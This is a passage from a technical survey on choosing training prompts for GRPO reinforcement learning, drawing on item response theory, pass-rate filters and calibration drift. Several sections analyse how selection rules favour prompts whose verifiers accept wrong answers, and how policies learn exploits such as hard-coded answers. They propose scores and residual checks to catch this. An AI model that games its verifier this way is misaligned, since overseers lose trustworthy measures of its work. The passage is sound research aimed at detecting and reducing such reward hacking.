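For groups of eight attempts, U, the probability that a group contains both passes and failures, is 0.992 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.337 at 0.05 or 0.95. Sha and colleagues call U a prompt's learnability and show why it suits GRPO. In every mixed group of G attempts, the squared advantages add up to G − 1, so the total for eight attempts is 7 whether one passes or four do. By this measure, a prompt's difficulty affects how often it provides a signal but not the signal's strength.

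Other measures lead to slightly different targets. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) adds up the absolute values of the advantages instead of their squares. For a group of eight, the total is about 7.5 with four passes and 4.9 with one. *CurES* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives the target √(p(1 − p)) from a limit on how much one small update can improve the average reward on a prompt.

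Item response theory's own measure is Fisher information, which is a²p(1 − p) under the 2PL. The table shows each measure as a percentage of its maximum for prompts with the same discrimination.

| Pass rate | Chance of mixed rewards (G = 8) | √(p(1 − p)) | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 84% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 92% | 84% |
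| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For groups of two, the probability of mixed rewards, U, is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the information under the 1PL. With larger groups, U stays near its maximum over a wider range of pass rates. With 64 attempts, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 gives mixed rewards 96% of the time. Choosing the prompts with the most information therefore selects a narrower range of pass rates than GRPO can use.

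Unlike U, information also depends on discrimination. If the policy passes each of two prompts half the time, one with a = 1 and the other with a = 2, the second has four times the information, but both have a 99% chance of mixed rewards. When the policy's ability then rises by 1, that chance falls to 92% for the first prompt and 64% for the second. A rule that ranks prompts by information would favour those that stop being useful for training sooner.

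Item information is better suited to deciding what to measure next. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it when a judge scores responses against many criteria. The method uses difficulty and discrimination to estimate how much information each unjudged criterion would add, which reduces calls to the judge and keeps the gains of ordinary GRPO.

### Generating first and filtering afterwards

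A fixed pass-rate band is the simplest rule. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, start each training step with the least-visited prompts. They generate 16 rollouts per prompt with the policy and keep only the prompts whose pass rate lies inside the band. Once they have 16 such prompts, they update the policy on them and discard the other rollouts.

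After ordinary GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 27.3% when the filter removed only groups whose answers all received the same reward, and 30.1% when the filter kept prompts with pass rates from 0.3 to 0.7. The narrowest range, from 0.4 to 0.6, gave 29.9% but could take longer to train because few prompts qualified. Filtering once before training, using pass rates from the starting policy or a larger model, gave between 26.3% and 28.4%.

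Some of these differences are probably noise. Filters that removed only hard prompts or only easy ones all did worse than no filter, with averages between 23.8% and 25.9%. One removed only the prompts the policy had failed every time. Those prompts provide almost no training signal, so it is hard to see why removing them would lower the average by 1.4 points.

The theoretical argument for choosing prompts with a pass rate of one half also depends on a strong KL penalty. Bae and colleagues measure what a prompt can teach by the divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β. They state that this divergence is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate, and this formula is largest at p = 0.5. It is a good approximation when β is large, but it is not a true lower bound. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5 it gives 12.5, while their exact expression for the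 divergence gives 4.3. At p = 0.1 the exact value is higher, at 6.7. When the penalty is weak, the divergence is therefore larger for hard prompts than for medium ones, so the support for choosing medium prompts comes mainly from the experiments.

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used training recipe, applies a looser rule called dynamic sampling. It keeps every prompt with at least one pass and one failure, discards the rest, and continues sampling until the batch is full. If half the prompts are discarded, filling the batch takes about twice as many rollouts. Koyluoglu found a similar proportion in a pool of 37,970 mathematics prompts, where an untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model passed either none or all of its eight attempts on 51.4% of the prompts.

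*DAPO* argues that the extra generation in dynamic sampling need not slow training, since the longest responses take up most of the generation time anyway, and reports reaching the same performance sooner with it. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, dynamic sampling added more than 25% to the computing time of each step, and after about step 75 the model improved less than one trained without it.

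*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the rule pushes training towards medium prompts. The rule discards two out of three groups for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05, although that may be the right prompt to train on next. The paper instead proposes making more attempts at hard prompts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

### Predicting the pass rate before generating

A rule that predicts pass rates can avoid generating rollouts that would be discarded. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Act Only When It Pays* that if a prompt's rollouts all receive the same reward in one pass through the data, they are more likely to do so in the next. Their method, GRESO, skips a prompt with a probability that grows with the number of consecutive times this has happened. It still tries such prompts occasionally, in case the policy has improved.

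*Can Prompt Difficulty Be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoPPS, which counts the passes and failures for each prompt. The counts define a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each pass rate is. Each prompt starts with one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure. If two of eight rollouts pass, the counts become 3 passes and 7 failures, for an estimated pass rate of 30%.

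Old results become less relevant as the policy changes, so MoPPS shrinks the counts towards their starting values before adding new results. If it shrinks them halfway and five of the next eight rollouts pass, the counts become 7 and 7, and the estimate is 50%. Without shrinking, it would be 44%. To choose a batch, MoPPS draws one random pass rate from each candidate's distribution and takes the prompts whose draws are closest to 50%. This technique, Thompson sampling, gives prompts with uncertain pass rates a chance of being chosen.

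On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 51.8% after training with MoPPS and 52.0% with dynamic sampling, which used four times as many rollouts. It averaged 48.6% with random selection, but performance collapsed during that run, which probably exaggerates random selection's gap from the other two methods.

MoPPS updates its estimate for a prompt only when the policy attempts that prompt. In Koyluoglu's 250-step runs, each prompt came up an average of 0.03 to 0.21 times, so most prompts would have kept their starting estimates under MoPPS. Koyluoglu instead sorted the prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model had passed. The method tracked how much the rewards varied within each bin, so every result updated the estimate for a whole bin.

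Accuracy on held-out problems started at 37.5%. This method raised the best accuracy to 42.9%, from 41.6% with random selection. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy. Selecting prompts once before training gave between half and two thirds of the gain. Across the 168 runs, random and adaptive selection worked best with different learning rates and different splits between prompts and rollouts, so comparing methods with the same settings can accidentally favour one of them.

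Some rules use a learned predictor to share information between prompts. PCL (prompt curriculum learning) uses a language model to estimate difficulty. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GPS, which trains a small network on the results for all prompts. The network predicts a prompt's pass rate from a numerical summary of the prompt's text and a summary of recent training. GPS then favours prompts with predicted pass rates near 0.5 and batches whose prompts differ from one another and from those in the previous batch.

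The next table gives the GPS paper's comparison of these rules on five mathematics benchmarks, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

| Rule | Accuracy, 1.5B | Training time, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Training time, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.9% | 16 hours | 65.5% | 40 hours |
| GRESO | 55.2% | 27 hours | 65.8% | 53 hours |
| MoPPS | 55.4% | 17 hours | 65.9% | 42 hours |
| PCL | 55.8% | 17 hours | 66.5% | 50 hours |
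| Dynamic sampling | 56.5% | 30 hours | 67.0% | 77 hours |
| GPS | 56.5% | 16 hours | 67.4% | 49 hours |

Accuracy differs by less than two points between the best and worst rules in each column. The rules differ much more in how much compute they use, which is the main reason to predict pass rates instead of measuring them.

An item response model shares information across prompts through its estimate of the policy's ability, much as GPS does through its summary of recent training. Under the 1PL, a prompt with difficulty b = 1 has a predicted pass rate of 27% when the policy's ability is 0. If results on other prompts raise the ability estimate to 1, the predicted pass rate rises to 50% without a new rollout on that prompt. MoPPS would not change its estimate until the policy tried the prompt again. This advantage disappears if a developer fits the item model once and never updates the ability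 estimate.

### A 2PL tested against the other rules

Sha and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running a 2PL item response model, DAPO, GRESO and MoPPS in the same training program. For each method, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times on 250 competition problems. Each run lasted 60 steps, with eight prompts per step and eight responses per prompt.

The paper's own method, ThinkPrior, starts with a smaller, 3-billion-parameter model that answers each problem 16 times. ThinkPrior gives the resulting pass rate the same weight as about four attempts by the larger model. It then picks the eight prompts with the highest expected U and adds the larger model's real results to the counts after each step. Because it averages U over the uncertainty in the pass rate, it favours prompts whose difficulty is well known. A prompt known to have a pass rate of one half scores 0.99, while one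 whose pass rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 scores 0.78.

The item response version used a 2PL model, fitted to a table of models' results on the prompts, to set the starting counts. After that, the program worked as before. This "2PL bank" supplied only a first guess at each prompt's pass rate and never tracked the policy's ability.

| Method | Silent groups in the first ten steps | Responses generated per step | Accuracy on MATH500 |
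|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.9% | 64 | 0.545 |
| GRESO | 41.3% | 64 | 0.525 |
| MoPPS | 42.5% | 64 | 0.561 |
| DAPO | 36.2% | about 138 | 0.605 |
| ThinkPrior without the smaller model | 20.4% | 64 | 0.528 |
| ThinkPrior | 13.8% | 64 | 0.561 |
| 2PL bank | 12.5% | 64 | 0.593 |
| ThinkPrior with DAPO | 15.8% | about 123 | 0.605 |

DAPO's silent groups are the ones it generated and discarded. GRESO and MoPPS started with no information about the prompts, so after ten steps they still had little.

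Good starting estimates clearly reduced early waste, but the 2PL model was hardly better than a smaller model's pass rates. The difference between 13.8% and 12.5% is only about three groups, since three runs of ten steps with eight groups per step contain 240 groups.

The accuracy figures are even less certain. In a larger set of 16 runs, ThinkPrior's final accuracy ranged from 0.452 to 0.612. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about three percentage points. Chance could therefore explain both the 2PL bank's 4.8-point lead over random selection and its 1.2-point deficit against DAPO, which generated about twice as many responses.

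Sha and colleagues also compared each starting estimate's ordering of the prompts with the ordering by pass rate over 32 samples per prompt. Over all 250 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.76 for the 2PL bank and 0.62 for the smaller model. Among the 76 prompts with U above 0.8 (a pass rate between about 18% and 82%), the correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.38, respectively. Correlations usually fall when the range narrows, but much of the 2PL bank's advantage came from ordering prompts that were too easy or too hard to be useful, which does little to improve selection.

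ThinkPrior's early benefit did not last on the small pool. Over all 60 steps, it wasted 968 responses, compared with 885 for the version without the smaller model. A prompt that the policy has learned to solve can keep a good score for a while because its old failures remain in the counts. The smaller model had also passed all or none of its attempts on 21 of the 76 useful prompts, so these started near the bottom of the ranking. On a pool of 1,200 prompts, ThinkPrior wasted about 17% fewer responses over 200 steps, although the ranges of the individual runs overlapped.

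The smaller model needed 4,000 responses to rate the 250 prompts, and adding ThinkPrior to DAPO saved about 875 responses per run. If every response took the same compute, the savings would make up for the ratings after five runs. It could take fewer runs because a smaller model uses less compute per response. A 2PL bank needs results from several models on every new prompt, so it is harder to justify for the same early benefit. The comparison also didn't include a 1PL model, so it is unclear whether estimating discrimination helped.

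### Rasch-based selection outside reinforcement learning

*ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rasch model to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate reference answers. ZPD stands for "zone of proximal development", from the educational theory that people learn best from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone.

The method first measures how improbable each reference answer is under the model, and treats examples with less probable answers as more difficult. If the model gets an easier-than-average example wrong, the method raises that example's difficulty to the average. It then rescales these values to serve as Rasch difficulties and finds the ability that best explains the model's right and wrong answers. Finally, it selects the examples with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the Rasch model's predicted probability of a correct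 answer and p(1 − p) is the item information.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 69.5% when trained on the 15% of the GSM8K training data that the method selected, compared with 64.9% for a random 15% and 69.3% for the full set. With 10% of the data, the method beat random selection by only 0.1 points.

These results are weak evidence for item response theory itself. There is only one respondent, and the difficulties come from the probability of the reference answers instead of a pattern of passes and failures. Once the difficulties are fixed, choosing the examples with the highest p(1 − p) is the same as choosing those whose difficulty is closest to the estimated ability. The results also don't show whether the method would work in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers.

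### How far adaptive selection helps

Random variation between runs makes all of these methods hard to judge. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines two to five given numbers to make a target number. Their schedule moves gradually from short puzzles to long ones, and the program tests the model on each length every 100 steps. The schedule then speeds up if the model is ahead, slows down if it is behind, and brings back more of the neighbouring lengths if the model has started to get worse at easy puzzles.

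Average accuracy over four seeds was 42.4% with the adaptive schedule, 35.0% with a fixed one and 26.4% with ordinary GRPO. The adaptive schedule beat the fixed one on every seed, by between 1.3 and 17 points. But the standard deviations were between 11 and 22 points, and Pant and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. Ordinary GRPO reached over 43% on two seeds and collapsed to 7.7% on the other two, so much of the adaptive schedule's average gain over it came from avoiding collapse.

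The average gain over the fixed schedule was 9.6 points for puzzles with two numbers, 11.5 with three, 6.9 with four and 1.8 with five, which the model rarely solved. In one run, accuracy on three-number puzzles improved even though the model practiced them less under the adaptive schedule than under the fixed one. The benefit of a prompt can therefore depend on what else the policy trains on, which scoring each prompt separately doesn't capture. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) also found that moving to moderately harder problems could improve performance, but moving further did not always help.

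### Why these rules can favour exploitable prompts

Every rule described so far uses the verifier's verdicts, so none of them can separate false passes from correct answers. In the earlier example, the policy has an ability of −2 and the prompt's verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers. The policy solves the task 5% of the time but earns the reward 24% of the time. These false passes raise the chance of mixed rewards from 0.32 to 0.89.

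The next table compares this prompt with one that is equally hard but has a sound verifier.

| Selection measure, with eight rollouts | Sound prompt | Exploitable prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mixed rewards, and so of passing DAPO's filter | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Chance of an observed pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Distance of the pass rate from a target of 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

If 10% of the hard prompts in a pool had this flaw, the flawed prompts would make up about 23% of the groups that pass DAPO's filter and 56% of those that pass the 0.2–0.8 band. The stricter filter therefore concentrates training more heavily on flawed prompts. In 64% of the exploitable prompt's mixed groups, none of the rewarded answers is correct, so these groups train the policy toward wrong answers.

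GRESO would have the same bias because it would skip the sound prompt more often, as that prompt produces silent groups more often. ThinkPrior could acquire the bias before training starts. Its smaller model and the policy share a verifier, and Sha and colleagues warn that the verifier's errors can affect both in the same direction. If the smaller model receives false passes on an otherwise impossible prompt, that prompt starts near the top of the ranking.

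The bias depends on the policy's ability. At an ability of 0, both prompts almost always give mixed rewards. At an ability of 2, the false passes slightly lower the chance of mixed rewards, from 0.32 to 0.27, because the policy already passes nearly every time. The bias is therefore greatest on prompts that are hard for the current policy, which is also where Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation develop.

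Choosing prompts by Fisher information avoids the bias only when the model has an accurate guessing parameter, which is the hardest parameter to estimate. Under a 3PL with the correct guessing parameter, the exploitable prompt has an information of only 0.016 at an ability of −2, because most of its passes are weak evidence of skill, while the sound prompt has 0.10. A 2PL fitted through the same rewards at abilities of −2 and 2 would give the exploitable prompt an information of 0.22 and rank it first.

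Even a well-fitted item model would fail on the exploit that takes skill to find. In that example, a policy with an ability of 0 solves the task 5% of the time but earns the reward 52% of the time, and that reward rate is close to ideal under every rule. The reward curve is also very steep, so its information is about 2, about 20 times that of an equally hard prompt with a sound verifier.

If the policy comes to exploit a prompt every time, all the responses in each group get the same reward, and pass-rate filters stop choosing the prompt. By then the policy has learned the exploit, and a filter that removes solved problems can't distinguish the prompt from one the policy has mastered. Where many prompts share a loophole, the filter would then choose the ones the policy exploits only some of the time, and training on them could lead the policy to use the exploit more widely.

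This argument comes from the formulas. The comparisons of selection rules measured accuracy and compute use, not reward hacking. A direct test could find a smaller effect, for example because real training pools contain too few exploitable prompts for selection to matter much.

### A proposed score that subtracts exploit risk

A developer could remove the preference for false passes by calculating U from the true success rate S instead of the reward rate R. The exploitable prompt would then score 0.32, the same as the sound one. But training on the exploitable prompt would still reinforce wrong answers, so the developer may want to rank it lower.

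The following score is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it:

score = U(R) − w × f × √((1 − R)/R)

Here f is the share of all rollouts that are false passes, which equals (1 − S)h in the earlier notation for reward curves. The expression f√((1 − R)/R) is the average advantage that goes to false passes. The weight w sets how much risk the developer accepts in exchange for a mixed group. The table shows the score for the exploitable prompt with w = 2.

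| Policy's ability | Chance of mixed rewards | Exploit risk | Score | Score of the sound prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.002 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

At an ability of −2, any weight above about 1.7 ranks the sound prompt first. At an ability of 0, the flawed prompt keeps most of its value because the policy solves the task honestly half the time. The skilled exploit would fall from a score of 0.99 to 0.08 at that ability. A developer could hold back a flawed prompt until the policy can solve it, instead of banning it throughout training.

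The score needs an estimate of f for every prompt, which verdicts alone cannot provide. A developer would have to run a stricter check, such as hidden tests, on a random sample of the rewarded rollouts. For the exploitable prompt at an ability of −2, f is 0.19, and its standard error is about 0.14 with eight rollouts and 0.05 with 64. Checking that many rollouts for every prompt in a large pool would take a lot of work. Prompts that share a test program could share an estimate, but the shared estimate would miss faults in individual tests.

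When a prompt has too little data to estimate f, setting f to zero makes the score favour prompts that nobody has checked. Using a cautious upper limit instead excludes many sound prompts until somebody checks them. One compromise is to check the prompts with the highest U first, since the selector is about to use them.

The stricter check can also reject correct answers. If it rejects 17% of them, the rate at which the science audit flagged clean solutions, a sound prompt with a pass rate of one half would have an apparent risk of 0.085. Its score would fall from 0.99 to 0.82, the same as the exploitable prompt's.

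The score also does not include how far an exploit spreads to other prompts. Multiplying the risk by an estimate of each prompt's influence, like the one in *SimHack*, would address this, but only for prompts from earlier training runs.

An item response model could help by using the strict and reward curves described earlier to predict S and R at abilities the policy has not reached yet. For the current policy alone, two measured pass rates would be enough.

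Researchers could also test this score on coding prompts that have a small test suite for the reward and a larger hidden one. They would compare ordinary U, U calculated from the stricter check, and the full score with several values of w, giving each the same total budget for rollouts and strict checks. The full score would be worth its extra complexity only if it reduced hacking more than U calculated from the stricter check, without losing accuracy on the hidden tests.

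## Keeping item parameters accurate as the policy changes

A developer who fits an item model before training will want to keep using it as the policy improves. The fitted parameters stay valid only if the policy's ability is all that changes, but the order of the prompts by difficulty and the shape of a prompt's curve can change too.

Suppose two coding prompts have difficulties of 0 and 1 under the 1PL. A policy with an ability of 0 passes the easier one 50% of the time and the harder one 27%. If its ability rises to 1 and the difficulties stay the same, the rates become 73% and 50%. But training might also teach the policy a library that only the harder prompt needs, which could make that prompt the easier of the two. Or the policy might learn that the harder prompt's tests accept hard-coded answers. Every later checkpoint could then pass that prompt nearly every time, whatever its general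 ability, and the prompt's item response curve would be high and almost flat.

### How quickly pass rates go out of date

In *DARE*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and compared several estimates of prompt difficulty with the current policy's failure rate. Even the failure rates from two fresh sets of rollouts of the same policy differed by about 0.17 on average. The existing estimates, which included each prompt's most recent failure rate, were off by more than 0.25, or two rollouts in eight, and their errors began to grow after about 40 steps.

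DARE estimates the current pass rate from old rollouts instead of collecting new ones. It stores each rollout with its probability under the policy that wrote it, then weights it by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to the stored one. Suppose two of eight stored rollouts passed. If the current policy is three times as likely to write each of those two and 0.8 times as likely to write each of the other six, the estimated pass rate is 6/(6 + 4.8), or 56%, instead of 25%. Zhou and colleagues report that this is about as accurate as sampling again. But because the method only reweights what earlier policies wrote, it cannot show that the policy has begun to use an exploit if no stored rollout contains one.

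More accurate estimates of prompt difficulty made training faster but did little to improve the final score. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the policy reached 69.8% both with DARE's estimates and with its own, less accurate ones. With random prompt selection, it reached 67.4%.

### Separating ability from difficulty

A stored pass rate depends on both the policy's ability and the prompt's difficulty, which change at different speeds. In *FADE*, Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) followed a GRPO run on NuminaMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. Pass rates stopped correlating with their earlier values within about 100 steps, while the difficulty ranking of problems within a skill stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. The training pool had 150,000 problems and each step used 256, so a given problem would come up about once every 590 steps, and a tracker that stores one pass rate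 per problem would usually hold an outdated value.

FADE therefore keeps a fast estimate of ability and a slow estimate of each prompt's difficulty. It predicts the log-odds that the policy passes prompt i at step t as

λᵢ·θₜ − bᵢ

where θₜ is a list of 32 abilities, one per skill, and bᵢ is the difficulty. The list λᵢ holds the prompt's loadings, which set how much each skill matters for it, much as discriminations do in a 2PL. The loadings come from the prompt's text. An embedding model turns every prompt into a list of numbers, and the 32 directions in which the prompts differ most become the skills. Training never changes the loadings.

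Each step begins by loosening the ability estimates: the filter multiplies them by 0.82 and increases their uncertainty. Then it compares its predictions with the new rollouts. Let yᵢ be roughly the observed log-odds of passing prompt i. The updates are

new θ = θ + V × (sum over the batch of wᵢλᵢ(yᵢ + bᵢ − λᵢ·θ))

new bᵢ = bᵢ + kᵢ(λᵢ·(new θ) − bᵢ − yᵢ)

V describes the remaining uncertainty about the abilities. The weight wᵢ grows with the number of rollouts and shrinks when the prompt's difficulty is uncertain. The fraction kᵢ shrinks as the filter processes the same prompt more often, so each difficulty estimate gradually stabilizes.

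For example, in a version with one skill and a loading of 1 for every prompt, ability and all difficulties start at 0, so every predicted pass rate is 50%. If the policy then passes an average of six out of eight rollouts across a batch of 256 prompts, ability rises to about 0.98 under the paper's default settings. A prompt with six passes keeps a difficulty near 0, because the rise in ability explains its result, while the difficulty of a prompt with four passes rises to about 0.66. For a prompt outside the batch with a difficulty of 0, the predicted pass rate rises to 73%, even though that prompt had no new rollouts.

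The paper's method would have trouble with this example. It centres the embeddings before extracting the skills, so the loadings on each skill average zero over the pool. Any change in θ then raises the log-odds of some prompts only by lowering those of others. An improvement shared by every prompt has to be captured by updating each prompt's difficulty, which is the slow process that FADE should avoid. Adding one skill with a constant loading would fix this. The published equations do not include such a skill, though the code might.

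### How well FADE predicts pass rates

Duncun and colleagues replayed a training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared each estimator's predictions with eight fresh rollouts per prompt. They define the Brier score as the average squared difference between predicted and observed pass rates, so lower scores are better. DPS, the per-prompt tracker in the table, keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each prompt.

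| Estimator | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight extra rollouts per prompt | 0.073 | 0.95 |
| FADE | 0.118 | 0.82 |
| FADE with one shared memory | 0.142 | 0.74 |
| FADE with random loadings | 0.158 | 0.66 |
| FADE without skills | 0.161 | 0.65 |
| DPS | 0.164 | 0.64 |

FADE needed 0.06 GPU-hours in total, compared with 42.8 for the extra rollouts. Without skills, it is hardly better than the per-prompt tracker. Sharing information between prompts with similar text lowers the Brier score from 0.161 to 0.142, even when ability and difficulty fade at the same rate. Using separate rates lowers it further to 0.118, so the two changes contribute about equally. The same-rate version used a single setting of 0.90, and a better choice might have narrowed the gap.

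The researchers also used FADE's predictions in four existing methods for selecting prompts or dividing rollouts among them. Compared with each method's own estimator, FADE raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.8 to 2.9 points, and by 1.3 to 1.8 points with a weaker 1-billion-parameter model. Compared with the best alternative estimator in each case, the gains were 0.9 to 1.5 points, and 0.6 to 0.9 points with the weaker model. The method that gained the most scored 35.0% with its own estimator, below ordinary GRPO's 37.0%, and 37.9% with FADE.

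Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a budget of 1.44 million rollouts, but 450 steps with 256 prompts per step and an average of eight rollouts per prompt gives only 0.92 million. Those steps cover 115,200 prompt visits, less than one pass over the 150,000 problems, yet the paper reports results for three epochs, which would take 3.6 million rollouts. The score of 0.073 for extra rollouts also seems too high, because under the stated definition two independent sets of eight rollouts should differ by at most 0.0625 on average. The researchers may have scored predictions against single rollouts instead. These may be reporting errors, but the case against per-prompt trackers depends on how often prompts recur, so the size of FADE's advantage needs an independent test.

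FADE also detects exploits poorly in its current form. It has no guessing parameter, so a floor created by an exploit would look like lower difficulty. Its loadings come from text, so new passes on one prompt raise the predictions for prompts with similar wording, whether or not they share its faulty tests. Its difficulty estimate also changes slowly, which smooths over sudden changes. After five earlier visits of eight rollouts each, one more visit moves the difficulty by only about a sixth of the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. A developer using such a filter should therefore save this gap, yᵢ + bᵢ − λᵢ·θ, at every visit. A run of large positive gaps on one prompt can warn of an exploit long before the smoothed difficulty would reveal it.

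### Re-estimating the parameters during a run

Rubric Response Theory, the method in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, takes the other route and keeps updating its item parameters. Its items are rubric criteria, its respondents are individual rollouts, and the chance that a rollout satisfies a criterion follows a 2PL:

P = Φ(a(q − b))

Here q is the quality of the rollout, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion.

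After each policy step, the method finds the quality that best explains each rollout's verdicts. It then holds those qualities fixed and adjusts the network slightly to make the observed verdicts more probable. The researchers tested whether updating helped by predicting the criteria's pass rates at the next step. On two datasets, the average correlation with the observed rates was 0.579 for a network frozen before training and 0.596 for the updated one, so the frozen parameters evidently remained quite useful. Updating raised the correlation by 0.027 on medical questions and 0.007 on science questions. It also added 0.5 points to the trained policy's average score on four datasets, though each version had only one training run.

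When the policy improves, FADE is meant to raise the estimated ability and leave the difficulties unchanged. Rubric Response Theory assumes at every step that quality is centred on zero, so the difficulties fall instead. This is harmless when the method compares rollouts to the same prompt, because they share one scale. But a developer who compares a criterion's difficulty at steps 100 and 400 would see a drop even if the criterion had not changed relative to the others.

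### Anchor prompts and linking

Testing organisations have the same problem when they calibrate questions with a new group of candidates. Each calibration sets its own zero and unit, so a stronger group makes every question look easier. To correct for this, testing organisations include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both calibrations and use them to convert the new scale into the old one. This conversion is called linking.

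Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, propose a method for recalibrating a growing bank of questions and test it on data from the Duolingo English Test. If the old ability equals A times the new ability plus B, then the parameters convert as

old b = A × new b + B, and old a = new a / A

A guessing parameter needs no conversion, because it is a probability.

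Suppose four anchor prompts have difficulties of −1, 0, 1 and 2 before training. A second calibration, with checkpoints from around step 400, gives −1.75, −0.5, 0.75 and 2. Neighbouring anchors are now 1.25 apart instead of 1, so A = 1/1.25 = 0.8. The average difficulty fell from 0.5 to 0.125, so B = 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.4. The later checkpoints therefore have an average ability of 0.4 on the original scale. A real link would need dozens of anchors, because an error in any one of four would distort the conversion.

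Matching means and spreads in this way is simple but ignores how precisely each difficulty is known. The proposed method instead matches whole curves in its final link, giving more weight to anchors with more responses and less to those that disagree with the rest. It repeats this calculation for many plausible sets of parameters so that the converted estimates include the link's uncertainty. Before the final link, the method fits a provisional one, drops the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and repeats this up to five times. The anchors' parameters don't all have to stay exactly the same, as long as their changes roughly cancel out.

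That condition could fail badly in reinforcement learning. *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations* reports simulations in which some items became easier and the others stayed the same. The stable items then seemed to become harder, especially when many items had changed, and testing more people did not help.

Suppose that learning the exploit lowers the difficulty of the 60 leaky prompts in the earlier pool of 100 by 1.5. The average difficulty then falls by 0.9. A developer who links on the whole pool would add 0.9 to every prompt's difficulty, so the leaky prompts would seem only 0.6 easier and the sound ones 0.9 harder. Dropping the worst-fitting prompts would increase the error, because those would be the sound ones. If only ten prompts were leaky, dropping the worst-fitting ones would work well, because the leaky prompts would seem 1.35 easier and the sound ones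 only 0.15 harder.

The choice of anchors matters even in ordinary exams. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) warns that this choice strongly affects which questions appear to have changed, and that there is no obvious way to make it. In the paper's example, question 10 was a natural candidate for an anchor, but a data-driven rule picked question 12.

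For a training run, the anchors should again be prompts with trusted verifiers. The developer should also keep the anchors out of training, so that the policy cannot memorise them or learn to exploit them directly. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) uses a similar safeguard in a simulated pool of 500 questions, some of which leak to between 5% and 10% of test takers. The method always includes at least five new, unexposed questions to measure average ability, because that also changes from one sitting to the next.

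Anchors must also cover the abilities that the policy will reach later. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted 2PL models to the benchmark results of 102 language models, held the item parameters fixed, and used them to choose questions for pretraining checkpoints of other models. As the open model OLMo1-7B improved, the most informative questions on a commonsense benchmark shifted from very easy to much harder ones. The number of questions needed for a fixed level of precision rose from around 20 at the start to more than 80 midway.

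By the information formula, an anchor with a = 1.5 and b = 0 has information of 0.56 at ability 0 but only 0.02 at ability 3. A set of anchors that works well at the start could therefore become nearly useless as the policy improves. Prompts that no calibration model could solve are also a problem. Hofmann and colleagues point out that a fixed model gives them all the same maximum difficulty and cannot rank them for a stronger model, so they recommend regular updates.

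Checking the anchors need not take many rollouts. With 100 anchors, eight rollouts each, and an average information of 0.3 per rollout, the estimate of the policy's ability has a standard error of about 0.06. In a run like FADE's, with about 2,000 rollouts per step, checking every 50 steps would add less than 1% to the number of rollouts.

A developer who recalibrates several times may also want to combine the results. Each Bayesian calibration includes a prior, so adding the evidence from four calibrations counts that prior four times. Precision is one over the squared standard error. If each calibration has a precision of 5, of which 4 comes from the prior, the sum is 20 and the apparent standard error is 0.22. Subtracting all four priors and adding one back leaves a precision of 8 and a more accurate standard error of 0.35. When Jewsbury and colleagues combined four quarterly calibrations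 with this correction, the difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data. This method assumes that the items have not changed, so a developer should check that first.

### Checking for item parameter drift

Item parameter drift is a change in an item's parameters that a change in ability does not explain. In the classic study, *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988) examined ten years of results from the College Board's physics test. Some questions became steadily harder or easier relative to the others, depending on their topic. Bock and colleagues attributed this to changes in what American schools emphasised in physics.

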